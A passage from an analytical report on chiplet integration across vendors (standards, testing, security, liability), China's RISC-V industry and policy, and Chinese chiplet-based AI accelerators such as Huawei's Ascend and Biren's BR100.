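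The real saving is probably smaller, because the newcomer can already license PCIe or memory circuits as IP blocks. A finished chiplet mainly spares it the work of fitting those circuits into a die and verifying them, and the cost of masks. The lower risk may matter more than the money saved, because a die that already works in other products is less likely to have a fault that forces another round of manufacturing.

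Chiplets are also less flexible than IP blocks, because buyers can usually remove unneeded features from an IP block before manufacture, while a chiplet is finished silicon. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplets Vs. Soft IP*, Mick Posner of Cadence describes a customer who wanted a 16-lane PCIe chiplet for its best networking product, then eight-lane and four-lane versions for cheaper ones. The four-lane version needed less than half the area. The vendor can use the 16-lane die in every product and waste silicon, or pay for another set of masks. The vendor therefore needs many customers who want exactly the same die, but those customers are unlikely to plan a product around a chiplet that doesn't exist yet.

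### What the link leaves open

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play*, Rob Kruger of Synopsys lists nine areas where a chiplet market needs standards, including power delivery, start-up, security and testing.

Testing is difficult because the vendor and the buyer each see only part of the system. The vendor tests the bare die, and the buyer has to test it again inside the package, using test patterns that the vendor supplies. These patterns can reveal how the die works, so the vendor may want to encrypt them, and test equipment makers would then have to support the encryption. A die can instead contain circuits that test it, but the buyer still needs evidence that those tests are thorough. Dies also heat up during testing, and Pratyush Kamal of Siemens EDA warns that testing even three stacked dies at once may be impossible.

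A working chiplet may still not fit in a package. Mayank Bhatnagar of Cadence gives the example of a 2.5 by 2.5 mm chiplet that is too wide for a 2 by 3 mm space, even though the areas are almost equal. The chiplet's UCIe connection also has to be on the correct edge, since wires in an advanced package can be at most about 2 mm long. TSMC's CoWoS, Intel's EMIB and Samsung's packaging deliver power to chiplets in different ways, so a chiplet designed for one may not work in another. A company that can't get CoWoS capacity therefore can't simply take the chiplets it has bought to Intel.

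The company that assembles the package also has to supply power to the dies and remove their heat. It needs to know how much current each die draws and how hot it gets, particularly next to HBM, which is sensitive to heat. Semiconductor Engineering's *Do We Have Enough Standards For An Open-Chiplet Ecosystem?* points out that there are hardly any standard formats for exchanging such data, so engineers have to work out each power supply individually. Mixed packages may also be unable to use some of UCIe's improvements. According to Peddie's *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* (2026), the new low-power mode requires both dies to use similar manufacturing processes, share supply voltages and sit less than about 5 mm apart. A 3nm compute die next to a cheap I/O die from an older process probably couldn't use this mode.

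Once the package has power, one die has to start the others in the right order. Recent versions of UCIe include methods for this, but the vendor must have built a chiplet that supports them. All the dies must use the same address map, which assigns each range of memory addresses to a particular memory or device. If the compute die uses a range for HBM while a network chiplet from another vendor uses it for its own settings, data meant for memory could overwrite those settings. The dies also need common rules for interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. When all the dies come from one company, its engineers can settle these matters early in the design.

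Security is also harder. An attacker who opens a package can tap the wires between dies much more easily than the wires inside a die. Separate power supplies for each die can also leak information about what it is calculating. One die usually holds the root of trust, the keys and code the system uses to check everything else, and the other dies must be compatible with it. Reela Samuel of Cadence, in Design & Reuse's *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, adds that someone could tamper with a chiplet every time it passes from one organisation to another. UCIe 4.0 addresses part of this. Besides the checks on each die's reported state, it protects management messages in both directions from alteration, according to TechPowerUp. But these measures can't rule out a back door built in by the chiplet's own designer.

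Who pays for a failed package may be the hardest question for a small company. If a $100 I/O chiplet fails in a package with $3,000 worth of compute dies and HBM, the company generally can't replace one die, so it has to scrap the whole package. proteanTecs' *Advanced Packaging Changes the Rules for Semiconductor Health and Performance Management* explains that engineers have limited ways to probe dies after assembly and may struggle to tell whether the fault lies in a chiplet, a link, the package or some combination. Other faults appear only after months of heating and cooling in a data centre. Each supplier can then show that its part passed its own tests. Standard terms for selling chips usually limit compensation to a refund or a replacement, here worth $100. A large buyer can negotiate or absorb the loss, but a start-up may be able to do neither, and a small chiplet vendor could hardly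 promise to pay for other companies' HBM.

Buying chiplets also makes a company more dependent on others for supply than licensing IP blocks does. A company that has licensed an IP block already has the design files, but one that buys chiplets needs a new delivery for every batch of accelerators. If the vendor stops production or a government blocks the sale, the company can't ship more accelerators once its stock of chiplets runs out. A replacement chiplet might have a different shape or address map, even if it has a UCIe port.

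### Standards for the whole package

Arm has done much of the early work on these gaps. Its Chiplet System Architecture is for systems with Arm processors, and more than 60 organisations had joined the effort by the time Arm published the specification, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Arm releases first public specification of its Chiplet System Architecture*. In October 2025 the Open Compute Project (2025) announced that Arm was contributing a version for any processor architecture, called the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture (FCSA). Version 1.0.0 took effect in February 2026, and anyone can download it.

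FCSA sorts chiplets into types, such as compute, hub and I/O, and specifies which other chiplets each type must connect to and how it handles memory, interrupts, security and debugging. In one of its two layouts, a hub chiplet provides the main memory and I/O for the whole package, and in the other the compute chiplets provide them. The chiplets can communicate over UCIe or Bunch of Wires. A RISC-V compute chiplet could in principle use the same hub as an Arm one, so a newcomer could combine an open ISA with bought chiplets. FCSA has several levels of compliance, so the newcomer would still have to check which level each one meets.

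FCSA was written mainly for servers. In October 2026, in Design & Reuse's *When AI Moves the World*, Posner announced an extension for robots, cars and other machines that have to react within a fixed time. No single supplier can guarantee the reaction time of a package with chiplets from several sources, so the rules have to cover the whole system.

The Open Compute Project has also worked on physical fit. It and the standards body JEDEC extended a file format so that design software can read a chiplet's dimensions, materials and pin positions. Since 2024 it has run an online Chiplet Marketplace, a catalogue of chiplets, design tools and services. This helps buyers find vendors, but two listed products won't necessarily work together.

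Tenstorrent's Open Chiplet Atlas, launched in October 2025, has a similar aim. It is royalty-free and covers five layers, from the physical connection to the software. Converge Digest's *Tenstorrent Launches Open Chiplet Atlas Ecosystem* reports more than 50 partners, including LG and the Japanese foundry Rapidus, and a version 0.7 draft specification. The project plans to test products against a reference called the "Golden Chiplet" and to hold events where vendors try out their chiplets together. These tests could help newcomers more than the specification, since two companies can follow the same text and still interpret a detail differently.

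The two projects overlap, and a small market might not support both. FCSA has Arm's influence behind it and a finished first version, while Tenstorrent's project also covers software. Tenstorrent would benefit from either, because it could sell compute chiplets to companies that don't want to design their own. Neither specification can settle prices, warranties or how long a vendor will keep making a die.

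### Products that combine vendors

HBM is the clearest success. JEDEC's standard fixes the bump positions and commands, and large volumes make it worthwhile for memory and accelerator companies to solve the remaining problems together. Even so, Samsung reportedly needed about 18 months to get its 12-layer HBM3E through Nvidia's tests. A start-up with fewer resources and a less mature standard will probably need more than a few weeks to integrate a new kind of chiplet.

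Semiconductor Engineering reported in April 2026 that, apart from HBM, the dies in a package all come from one company. AMD designed both the compute and I/O dies in its Instinct MI300 accelerators and connects them with its own Infinity Fabric. Nvidia likewise designed both halves of Blackwell. A product can use UCIe or several foundries and still come from one vendor. The Korean start-up Rebellions designed all four of the compute dies that its Rebel-Quad accelerator connects over UCIe. Intel has sold PC processors that combine dies made by TSMC with dies it made itself, but Intel designed them to work together.

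Designing Electronics' *To unlock the true power of chiplets* claims that advanced packaging is almost impossible to get for products that will sell fewer than a million units. Judging by Rebellions' chip, that seems too strong for AI accelerators, which sell at high prices and often in far smaller numbers. The claim does fit the general experience that packaging companies serve their largest customers first.

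Dies from independent designers have shared a package before. In 2018 Intel sold a laptop processor with an AMD GPU in the same package, connected by PCIe, but announced the following year that it would discontinue the product. In 2023 Intel demonstrated Pike Creek, a test chip in which an Intel die exchanged data over UCIe with a Synopsys die made by TSMC. The demonstration showed that the link can work across two companies and two foundries, but it did not address supply or liability.

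Some companies now offer UCIe chiplets for use in other companies' packages. Alphawave announced an I/O chiplet in 2024, and Ayar Labs announced one in 2025 that converts electrical signals to light. Semiconductor Engineering's *Partitioning In The Chiplet Era* reports that most chiplets are still for their makers' own use, but that this is starting to change, particularly for memory and I/O. It is much harder to find an accelerator on sale that joins such a chiplet to an independent company's compute die over UCIe. Qualcomm bought Alphawave in December 2025, so Alphawave is no longer an independent supplier.

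Altium's *Why Future Electronics Designs Might Be Chiplet-Based* predicts that companies will not mix chiplets freely on a large scale until the 2030s. That is plausible for buying chiplets from a catalogue, but partnerships between two companies could produce results sooner. For example, the 2025 deal between Intel and Nvidia includes PC processors that contain Nvidia GPU chiplets. Nvidia's bridge chiplet for NVLink Fusion has a UCIe port, so a customer who places it next to its own accelerator die would have the kind of multi-vendor package that UCIe's supporters hoped for. One of the first high-volume accelerators to connect independent vendors' dies over UCIe may therefore contain an Nvidia chiplet.

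## China's adoption of RISC-V

China probably ships more RISC-V chips than any other country. Most are small controllers for household devices, meters and cars, and have little to do with AI. But in 2026, Chinese companies also released server processors and AI systems based on RISC-V, and the national government included the architecture in its five-year plans.

### Why Chinese companies choose it

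A company that builds on RISC-V doesn't depend on a licence that a foreign supplier could withdraw, because nobody owns the architecture. 科技日报's *我国芯片攻关再突破!有何技术优势,带来哪些重要成果* (2026) presents this as more important than the savings or the flexibility. Alibaba faced a related problem in 2022, when Arm would not sell the company its fastest server cores. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, Chinese state bodies and research institutes also like RISC-V because they see it as geopolitically neutral.

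Cost is the other attraction. *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026), an article on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, describes licence fees of millions of dollars for a high-end chip as an insurmountable barrier to start-ups. That seems exaggerated, since a set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs about $40 million whichever ISA it uses. Fees matter more for cheap chips, where a royalty of a few cents can take a noticeable part of the profit.

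Zijing Semiconductor, a car-chip maker in Hunan province, had both motives. 湖南日报's *湖南造RISC-V车规芯片量产上车* (2026) reports that the company chose RISC-V because Arm's fees were high and its supply uncertain. Chinese suppliers provided only 11.9% of the country's automotive chips in the first quarter of 2026. Zijing, which the carmaker Great Wall Motor helped to set up, started with chips that control things like lights and seats. One car can use 17 of them, and a carmaker can replace them without redesigning the rest of the vehicle. The company has shipped more than 10 million automotive chips in total, but it expects orders of only about 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) by the end of the year, enough to buy roughly 145 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at $30,000 each.

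### From draft guidance to five-year plans

In March 2025, the Reuters article *China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide* (Pan and Goh, 2025) reported that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V across the country. The bodies included the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the patent office. Two unnamed sources said the guidance could come out that month, though the date might change. There is no public sign that it was ever published. The agencies may have dropped it or used the draft in later plans.

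RISC-V entered national policy in April 2026, when Xiong Jijun, a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, named its faster deployment as a priority for 2026–30, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* (2026). The ministry also announced a scheme to let AI chips from different Chinese vendors work together in one computing cluster. That could help small accelerator companies more than RISC-V does, because a customer could add their chips to a cluster without replacing everything else.

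In September the ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, issued a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that calls for "research, development and industrialisation" of RISC-V. In 新华社's *我们的“十五五”丨未来五年，电子信息产业靠什么升级* (2026), this takes up half a sentence, alongside a call to install Chinese operating systems such as OpenHarmony on more devices. The plan sets industry-wide targets, including revenue of 30 trillion yuan by 2030, but press accounts mention no quota, budget or deadline for RISC-V.

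Local governments have been more specific. Beijing's industrial plan for the same period promises shared development platforms for RISC-V and for chiplets, 东方财富网 reports. Chongqing adopted a RISC-V action plan in 2025, and Chengdu's high-tech zone set up a fund of 1 billion yuan (about $145 million). Zijing moved its headquarters to Changsha, the capital of Hunan, because the city offered it long-term investment and introduced it to other investors. With so many cities competing for the same kind of company, some will probably pay for chips nobody needs. The September plan itself directs officials to curb wasteful competition among electronics manufacturers, according to 证券时报's *卡位人工智能机遇强化全链条攻关 电子信息制造业发展“十五五”规划发布*.

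### The working committee and China's own standards

The RISC-V working committee of the China Electronics Standardization Association brings Chinese companies together to write industry standards and find customers for RISC-V products. It is separate from RISC-V International and can't change the international specification. The chip company ESWIN holds the committee's rotating presidency and has a seat on RISC-V International's board.

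At the October 2026 RISC-V Summit China in Shenzhen, the committee's executive secretary-general, Zhou Meng, said China had more than 300 "open application scenarios" for RISC-V. Zhou took the number as a sign of large growth potential, according to Zhang's *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026). A scenario is a job for which a public body or company is willing to try RISC-V products, so 300 of them could still mean modest sales. Zhou also said 37 RISC-V chips had passed the OpenHarmony community's certification, according to 东方财富网.

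A government committee, SAC/TC599, is working on formal national standards for RISC-V. In January 2026 it called for proposals to translate the international specifications and to develop China's "independent" extensions, including matrix and tensor instructions, along with standards for RISC-V-based GPUs and other AI processors. SESEC (2026), the European standards bodies' office in China, summarised the call in English.

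RISC-V International has yet to ratify any of its own matrix extensions, so a Chinese one could come first. Chinese companies would then have a stable target for their software, but that software wouldn't run on foreign chips that followed the later international standard. In July, Alibaba's vice-president Qi Xiaoning told a Hong Kong conference that American, Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and European companies were building a single ecosystem (Shen, 2026, *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research*). Separate standards would fit poorly with that description. The Chinese committee could avoid a split by adopting one of the international drafts. Chinese organisations hold 12 of the 29 votes on RISC-V International's technical steering committee, so they have good reason to settle the matter there.

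### What the shipment figures count

American and Chinese commentators often repeat that China shipped half of the world's RISC-V chips in 2022. That figure counts units, most of which were small controllers. Newer figures are just as easy to misread because they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion chips in 2025 | SHD Group, a market research firm | Worldwide shipments of chips with RISC-V cores |
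| Over 3 billion chips, "half" of the world total | 钛媒体's *中国RISC-V，百花齐放* (2026), which gives neither a source nor a clear year | Chinese shipments |
| Over 6 billion chips | Alibaba | All shipments so far of chips with its XuanTie cores |
| 25% of processors worldwide | Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | RISC-V's share, apparently in units |
| 37.7 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) in 2025 | Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy | Sales in China of chips with RISC-V as the main processor |

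Three billion is 43% of 6.9 billion, so "half" slightly overstates China's share if both figures refer to 2025. By value, China's share is smaller. Frost & Sullivan puts the world market at 130.6 billion yuan and China's at 37.7 billion, or 29%. Dai Weimin, chairman of the Chinese IP vendor VeriSilicon, puts the Chinese market at $24 billion in 2025, about a quarter of SHD's world total of $94 billion. Both calculations appear to measure what customers in China buy, including from foreign suppliers, so Chinese companies' own share could be even lower.

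The two world totals also differ by a factor of five, since 130.6 billion yuan is about $19 billion. SHD's total implies an average price of nearly $14 per chip, although many controllers sell for less than a dollar. SHD most likely includes expensive chips in which RISC-V has only a supporting role, such as Nvidia's GPUs, which contain 10 to 40 RISC-V control cores. If so, part of the "RISC-V market" consists of sales that Nvidia would have made even if its GPUs used a different controller.

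China's RISC-V products are mostly modest. Espressif has used RISC-V cores of its own design in all its new wireless chips since 2020. Allwinner's D1, which has a XuanTie core, is used in robot vacuum cleaners and smart speakers. An industry forum near Shanghai has promoted more than 40 Chinese RISC-V chips, and over 90% of them have reached mass production, according to 钛媒体's *滴水湖论坛累计推介超40款国产RISC-V芯片，量产率超90%*. That rate is high for new chips, but the listed uses range from wearables to industrial control and don't include data centres.

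### Server processors

Alibaba's research arm designs the XuanTie cores and licenses them to other companies. The fastest, the C950, scores above 70 on SPECint2006, a benchmark that measures the speed of one core on ordinary programs. 钛媒体 calls this score a record for RISC-V, though the publisher retired the benchmark in 2018.

A server also needs its cores to work well together. Meng Jianyi, chief scientist of the research arm, said in Shenzhen that XuanTie designs kept about 78% of their ideal speed with 128 cores, so 128 cores did the work of about 100. Meng also claimed an advantage of more than 10% over unnamed mainstream processors when running AI agents, after Alibaba had tuned the hardware and software for each other. Agents carry out tasks in many steps and give the host CPU more work than a simple chatbot does.

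SpacemiT launched a complete chip, the V100, at the summit. According to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026), it has 46 cores, uses 120 watts and is made on a 12-nanometre process. SpacemiT says it is the first chip to meet the full RISC-V server specification, so a data centre should be able to install standard software on it. SpacemiT's founder, Chen Zhijian, said development took about three years.

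The V100 is still far behind the leading server processors. Since 2024, AMD has sold 192-core server processors made on a 3-nanometre process. SpacemiT suggests AI training as one use for the V100, but its eight memory channels deliver at most 307 gigabytes per second, compared with 512 for Tenstorrent's inexpensive Blackhole card. The V100 is better suited to use as a host CPU or in a storage server.

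Other Chinese companies have begun with similar work. Xi Honghai, chief technology officer of the RISC-V server maker Yuanshi, told a Beijing forum in September that RISC-V was entering data centres through management and storage and would gradually take on heavier computing. ZTE's chip division has designed the Zhufeng 200 as a host CPU for large AI inference systems.

### XiangShan

Six of the V100's cores come from XiangShan, an open-source project led by the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other 40 are SpacemiT's own. *我国芯片研发重要成果“香山”“如意”系统发布* (帅 and 褚, 2026) reports that the XiangShan project publishes the processor core, the network that connects cores, and the development tools. A company can therefore study and change a fast core without needing anything from Arm or SiFive.

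The project's current generation, Kunminghu, scored 16.5 points per gigahertz on the 2006 benchmark, according to Design & Reuse's *China’s tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026). The V100 runs its XiangShan cores at up to 2.1 GHz, so they should score around 35, half as much as Alibaba's C950. At the summit, the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip, the project's other main developer, released a third version of Kunminghu with 22 points per gigahertz and began work on another with a target of 26. At 3 GHz, the third version would come close to the C950's score, but a design needs a good manufacturing process to run that fast.

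The project funds this work in an unusual way, by sharing the cost among several companies, some of which compete with each other. According to *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (冀, 2026), China Mobile, China Telecom, ZTE, Alibaba and Tencent are all helping to develop the next Kunminghu design. Alibaba also sells cores of its own. The companies can share the cost of a core because customers don't choose a phone network or a cloud service for its processor core. SpacemiT contributes changes it made for the V100 to public software projects such as Linux, so that other RISC-V companies can use them.

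Companies that use an open core still have a lot of work to do. SpacemiT took three years to finish a server chip, even with XiangShan available. The XiangShan project also can't prevent foreign companies from using its code, but its backers seem not to mind, since more users would help with testing and software.

### AI systems

Three RISC-V products that Chinese companies showed in 2026 are aimed at AI work, and they take different approaches.

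The LX500, from the start-up Lanxin, puts 48 RISC-V cores and an AI engine on one chip. The engine performs 75 trillion 8-bit operations per second (75 TOPS). Jia Xinxia, Lanxin's chief technology officer, explained that an ordinary AI server keeps copying data between the CPU's memory and the accelerator's memory. On the LX500, the CPU cores and the AI engine share the same memory, so this copying is unnecessary. This helps most with long conversations, for which the model has to keep a growing store of earlier results.

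Sophgo's SRM31 is a server with a 64-core RISC-V CPU and a terabyte of fast memory. It can do a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, almost certainly using separate AI engines. To reach that speed on their own, the CPU cores would each have to complete about 6,000 operations per clock cycle at 2.6 GHz, more than the matrix unit in one of Tenstorrent's Tensix cores.

Evas, another start-up, showed a system of 32 to 128 accelerator cards at a Shanghai AI conference in July. The cards use its RISC-V-based Epoch chip and communicate over a link that Evas designed. 云鹏 (2026) writes in *刚刚，业界首个RISC-V AI算力超节点方案，首秀WAIC 2026* that the system is comparable to existing flagship systems, but gives no figure for its speed. The article relies heavily on the company's account, so the claim deserves little weight until someone publishes a test.

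Nvidia and Huawei publish ratings for their chips. The table uses figures without "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and can double the advertised speed. However, Sophgo and Lanxin don't specify whether their figures include it.

| Product | 8-bit operations per second | Compared with one B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanxin LX500, one chip | 75 trillion | 1.7% |
| Sophgo SRM31, whole server | 1,000 trillion | 22% |
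| Huawei Ascend 950PR, one chip | 1,000 trillion | 22% |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell), one GPU | 4,500 trillion | 100% |
| Nvidia Rubin, one GPU | about 17,500 trillion | about 390% |

The LX500's engine is in the same class as the AI circuit in a good laptop processor. It could run small models alongside a database or website, but it doesn't compete with data-centre accelerators. Sophgo's server does arithmetic only as fast as a single Huawei chip. The server's terabyte of memory is more useful, since it can hold DeepSeek R1, whose 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A customer who wanted to run such a model privately for a few users might accept the low speed if the price were low enough.

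Sun Haitao, a manager at a China Mobile subsidiary, made roughly that argument in 2025. Sun said a RISC-V system costing 10 million yuan might reach only 30% of the level of Nvidia or Huawei, but three of them could still cost less. This holds if the Nvidia or Huawei system costs more than about 33 million yuan. The calculation leaves out the extra electricity and floor space, and assumes that a job can be split three ways without loss, which is nearly true of serving many independent users but not of training one large model.

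Evas recently raised nearly 2 billion yuan at a valuation of almost 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), according to 冀. It is trying to reduce the software problem that has held back Tenstorrent and others. The company says that AI agents now write and tune its kernels on real hardware in days instead of weeks. It also plans to publish a virtual instruction set, like Nvidia's PTX, so that programs written for one generation of its chips will run on the next. This plan suggests that its AI instructions change between generations, as they do at companies that don't use RISC-V.

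### What speakers in Shenzhen said was missing

The summit was meant to promote RISC-V, so its speakers' complaints are fairly credible. YashanDB's database runs on RISC-V but is still slow in the most important tasks, though the company's Chen Zhibiao gave no figures for the gap. Chen said other Chinese processors had also once been far behind x86 and had caught up considerably after years of work on storage access, response times and handling many users at once. Chen's comparison implies that the gap comes from a lack of tuning and that RISC-V companies can close it.

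Tuning software takes longer when every chip is different. Rong Zhicheng, co-founder of the server-chip company RiVAI, said adapting and optimising the software for a single high-end processor can take more than a year. Ji compared the vendors' private extensions to dialects whose speakers can't understand one another. Meng called the fragmentation a phase and expected common specifications to reduce it, though not quickly.

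Xu Qingwei, who markets Lanxin's chips, said that at least 90% of the software a bank or factory needs is the same everywhere, but projects stall on the last 1–5%, such as a particular financial database or a specialized industrial tool, which has to be adapted for each customer. Xu expected four or five companies to be selling comparable RISC-V servers by 2028, a basic ecosystem for AI servers by 2030, and one that is reasonably pleasant to use only by 2035.

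He Ning, ESWIN's chief technology officer, was more optimistic, but still placed the turning point for high-value products after 2028. Until then, he expects companies to work mainly on getting these products made at all. These forecasts come from people who sell RISC-V chips, so the actual dates may well be later.

Large customers also object that nobody has yet proved RISC-V in large clusters, as Wang Xuliang of China Telecom's research institute told the Beijing forum (卢, 2026, *助推RISC-V从“可用”走向“好用”，RISC-V开放算力论坛在京成功举办*). China Telecom has built a test cluster with more than 1,000 cores. About two dozen V100 chips would be enough for a cluster of that size, while a big AI data centre has tens of thousands of accelerators.

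According to 冀, a few exhibitors had orders for 60,000 units but had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000, because foundries give priority to larger customers.

Sun Yanbang, a co-founder of SpacemiT, said that replacing an x86 or Arm system that already works may not be worth the trouble. Sun sees more promise in robots, AI devices and private AI servers because their software isn't settled yet. An August article in 钛媒体 similarly predicts that RISC-V will replace its rivals selectively, and that x86 will keep databases and conventional company servers for a long time.

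### ESWIN's listing

ESWIN Computing began trading in Hong Kong on 9 October 2026, and the Chinese press called it the "first RISC-V stock". Its founder, Wang Dongsheng, previously founded BOE, one of the world's largest display panel makers. The company's market value passed HK$30 billion ($3.8 billion). 冀 notes that the listing's main early investors were local state funds and industrial companies, so the price reflects government support as well as private confidence.

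Revenue grew from 1.75 billion yuan in 2023 to 2.43 billion in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *国产RISC-V有了新叙事* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it was 494 million, 18% more than a year earlier. Most revenue used to come from chips for displays, multimedia and connectivity. The computing business, which includes chips for cars and robots, had sales of 375,000 yuan in 2023. Its sales reached 320 million in 2025 and 223 million in the first quarter of 2026, or 45% of total revenue that quarter.

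That is very fast growth, but the same figures imply that revenue from ESWIN's other products fell from about 530 million yuan in an average quarter of 2025 to 271 million in the first quarter of 2026. Part of the drop could be seasonal. The listing shows that a company can raise money and win customers with RISC-V chips, though ESWIN did so mostly outside the data centre.

钛媒体's article is based on an interview with Xu Yinchuan of Lighthouse Capital, which advised ESWIN and invested in it, so Xu's praise for the company is to be expected. More surprisingly, given that Lighthouse invests in RISC-V designers, Xu thinks new entrants may have little chance in chip design for now and sees better prospects in manufacturing equipment and materials.

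### Do China's leading accelerators need RISC-V?

Huawei sells more AI accelerators than any other Chinese company. Its Ascend chips and Cambricon's chips use in-house instruction sets for AI arithmetic. Other well-known Chinese suppliers include Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren. None of them appears to use RISC-V for this arithmetic either, even though Alibaba is China's most prominent RISC-V designer.

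Some of these companies may use RISC-V for the small control processors on their chips, as Nvidia does, but they rarely disclose such details. If Arm stopped supplying control cores, a Chinese accelerator company could switch to RISC-V, though the switch would take time and engineering work.

The host CPU is a more serious dependency. Many Chinese AI servers use x86 processors, and Huawei's CPUs use the Arm instruction set. If a government blocked sales of foreign server processors, buyers would have only Huawei, a few other Chinese suppliers and their existing stock. RISC-V chips such as the V100 and the Zhufeng 200 would then be valuable even if they were slower, because a host CPU mostly has to keep the accelerators busy. For now, RISC-V is mainly insurance against such a ban for Chinese AI companies.

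Investors value Moore Threads and MetaX, which sell GPUs with their own instruction sets, more highly than ESWIN, which uses RISC-V. On 10 September 2026 Moore Threads was worth 171 billion yuan and MetaX 198 billion, after their shares had fallen by 40–50% from the year's highs. Each figure is more than six times what ESWIN was worth a month later.

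## Chiplets as China's answer to limits on manufacturing

An open instruction set doesn't help a chip company print smaller transistors. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process Nvidia chose for its Rubin GPUs fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold lead in density until at least 2030. Chiplets can partly make up for this, because a company whose dies each hold half as many transistors can put more dies in the package.

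### What extra dies can make up for

Lost arithmetic capacity is what chiplets can most easily recover. Two full-size dies on TSMC's process have a total area of about 1,600 mm², and matching their transistor count at SMIC's density would take about 3,200 mm². No foundry can print a single die that large, but a designer could combine eight dies of 400 mm² each.

Smaller dies also improve yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. Huawei made this reduction in die size between its Ascend 910C and Ascend 950 accelerators, probably because SMIC makes more of the newer chip's dies. If the assumed 70% yield is about right, the change roughly doubled the working silicon from each wafer.

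Adding dies doesn't reduce the energy per operation. Two dies do twice the work for twice the power, plus a little for the link, and each operation uses more energy on an older process. Huawei's Tingbo He argues in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) that this matters less than it seems, because moving data accounts for over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster. Huawei has an obvious interest in that view, and spreading a job over more dies also means moving more data between them.

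Memory bandwidth is harder to recover than arithmetic because memory connects along the edge of the silicon. A square die with 20 mm sides has an area of 400 mm² and 80 mm of edge. Four of them in a square block have four times the area but only twice the outer edge, 160 mm, so the chip has four times the arithmetic and room for only twice the memory connections. Tingbo He regards this mismatch as the main reason placing ever more silicon side by side will stop working.

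Nvidia has the same problem, though, and its denser silicon has even less chip edge per unit of arithmetic. China's more urgent problem is getting enough HBM, which US controls restrict. The first version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses slower memory instead. The chip has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, half as much as the older 910C.

### Designs from Huawei, Biren and the Academy of Sciences

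| Chip | Compute dies | Process | Link between dies | Stated peak, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 2, about 665 mm² each | 7nm, many dies from TSMC | Apparently in-house | About 780 trillion, 16-bit |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (2026) | 2, about 400 mm² each | SMIC N+3 | Apparently in-house | 1,000 trillion, 8-bit |
| Biren BR100 (2022) | 2, 1,074 mm² in total | TSMC 7nm | 896 GB/s, in-house | 1,024 trillion, 16-bit |
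| "Zhejiang" Big Chip (2023) | 16 | 22nm | Shared wires, in-house | None given |

The 910C figure is inferred from Epoch AI's production totals. With 4-bit numbers, the Ascend 950 can do 2,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. Matching the B300 would take 14 Ascend dies with a combined area of 5,600 mm², more than six times the area a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 are 5.5 times that limit, and they also have to hold the memory. This comparison favors Nvidia because it tuned the B300 for 4-bit work, but matching a B200 with 8-bit numbers would still take nine Ascend dies.

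Huawei therefore also joins many packages into one system, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. More than 1,000 systems built from the 910C were in use by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had 384 chips, with two compute dies per chip, they would contain about 770,000 compute dies.

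Huawei had planned to double performance in each of its next two generations, the 960 and the 970. Epoch AI expects the manufacturing process to increase density by only about 20% over that period, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more of them. Huawei has since split the 960 into two chips and moved the training version forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The other version, the 960PR, should have twice the 4-bit performance previously expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

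Biren, a Shanghai GPU company, has provided the best evidence that joining dies made on an older process can work. Its two-die BR100 has a peak of 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to AIwire (2022), compared with 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100, which is a single die made on a newer process. Biren claimed 30% more performance and 20% better yield than a single-die design, according to Wccftech. The yield claim is plausible if Biren meant percentage points, because at 0.1 defects per square centimetre the simple yield formula gives 58% for each half and 34% for one die of the full area. Splitting the chip also gave Biren two products from one tape-out, the BR100 and the BR104. *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* (Byrne and Demler) describes the BR104 as a 300-watt card that uses a single die.

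The link between the BR100's dies has less than a tenth of the bandwidth of the link between the two halves of Nvidia's Blackwell. Programs that constantly exchange data between the dies would probably fall well short of the chip's peak performance. Biren also relied on TSMC to make the dies and package them using CoWoS, and it lost access to TSMC after the US controls of October 2022. The BR100 therefore shows what Chinese designers can do with chiplets, but doesn't show whether Chinese factories could make such a chip.

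Biren joined the Entity List in October 2023 and has since relied more on domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. It expected to start mass production of a successor, the BR166, in the second half of 2025, and had about $159 million in outstanding orders that December (Pandaily's *Biren Technology Begins IPO Today*). In July 2026 it presented systems of up to 1,024 cards that use its next-generation BR2xx, which also uses chiplets and adds 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, according to Converge Digest (2026).

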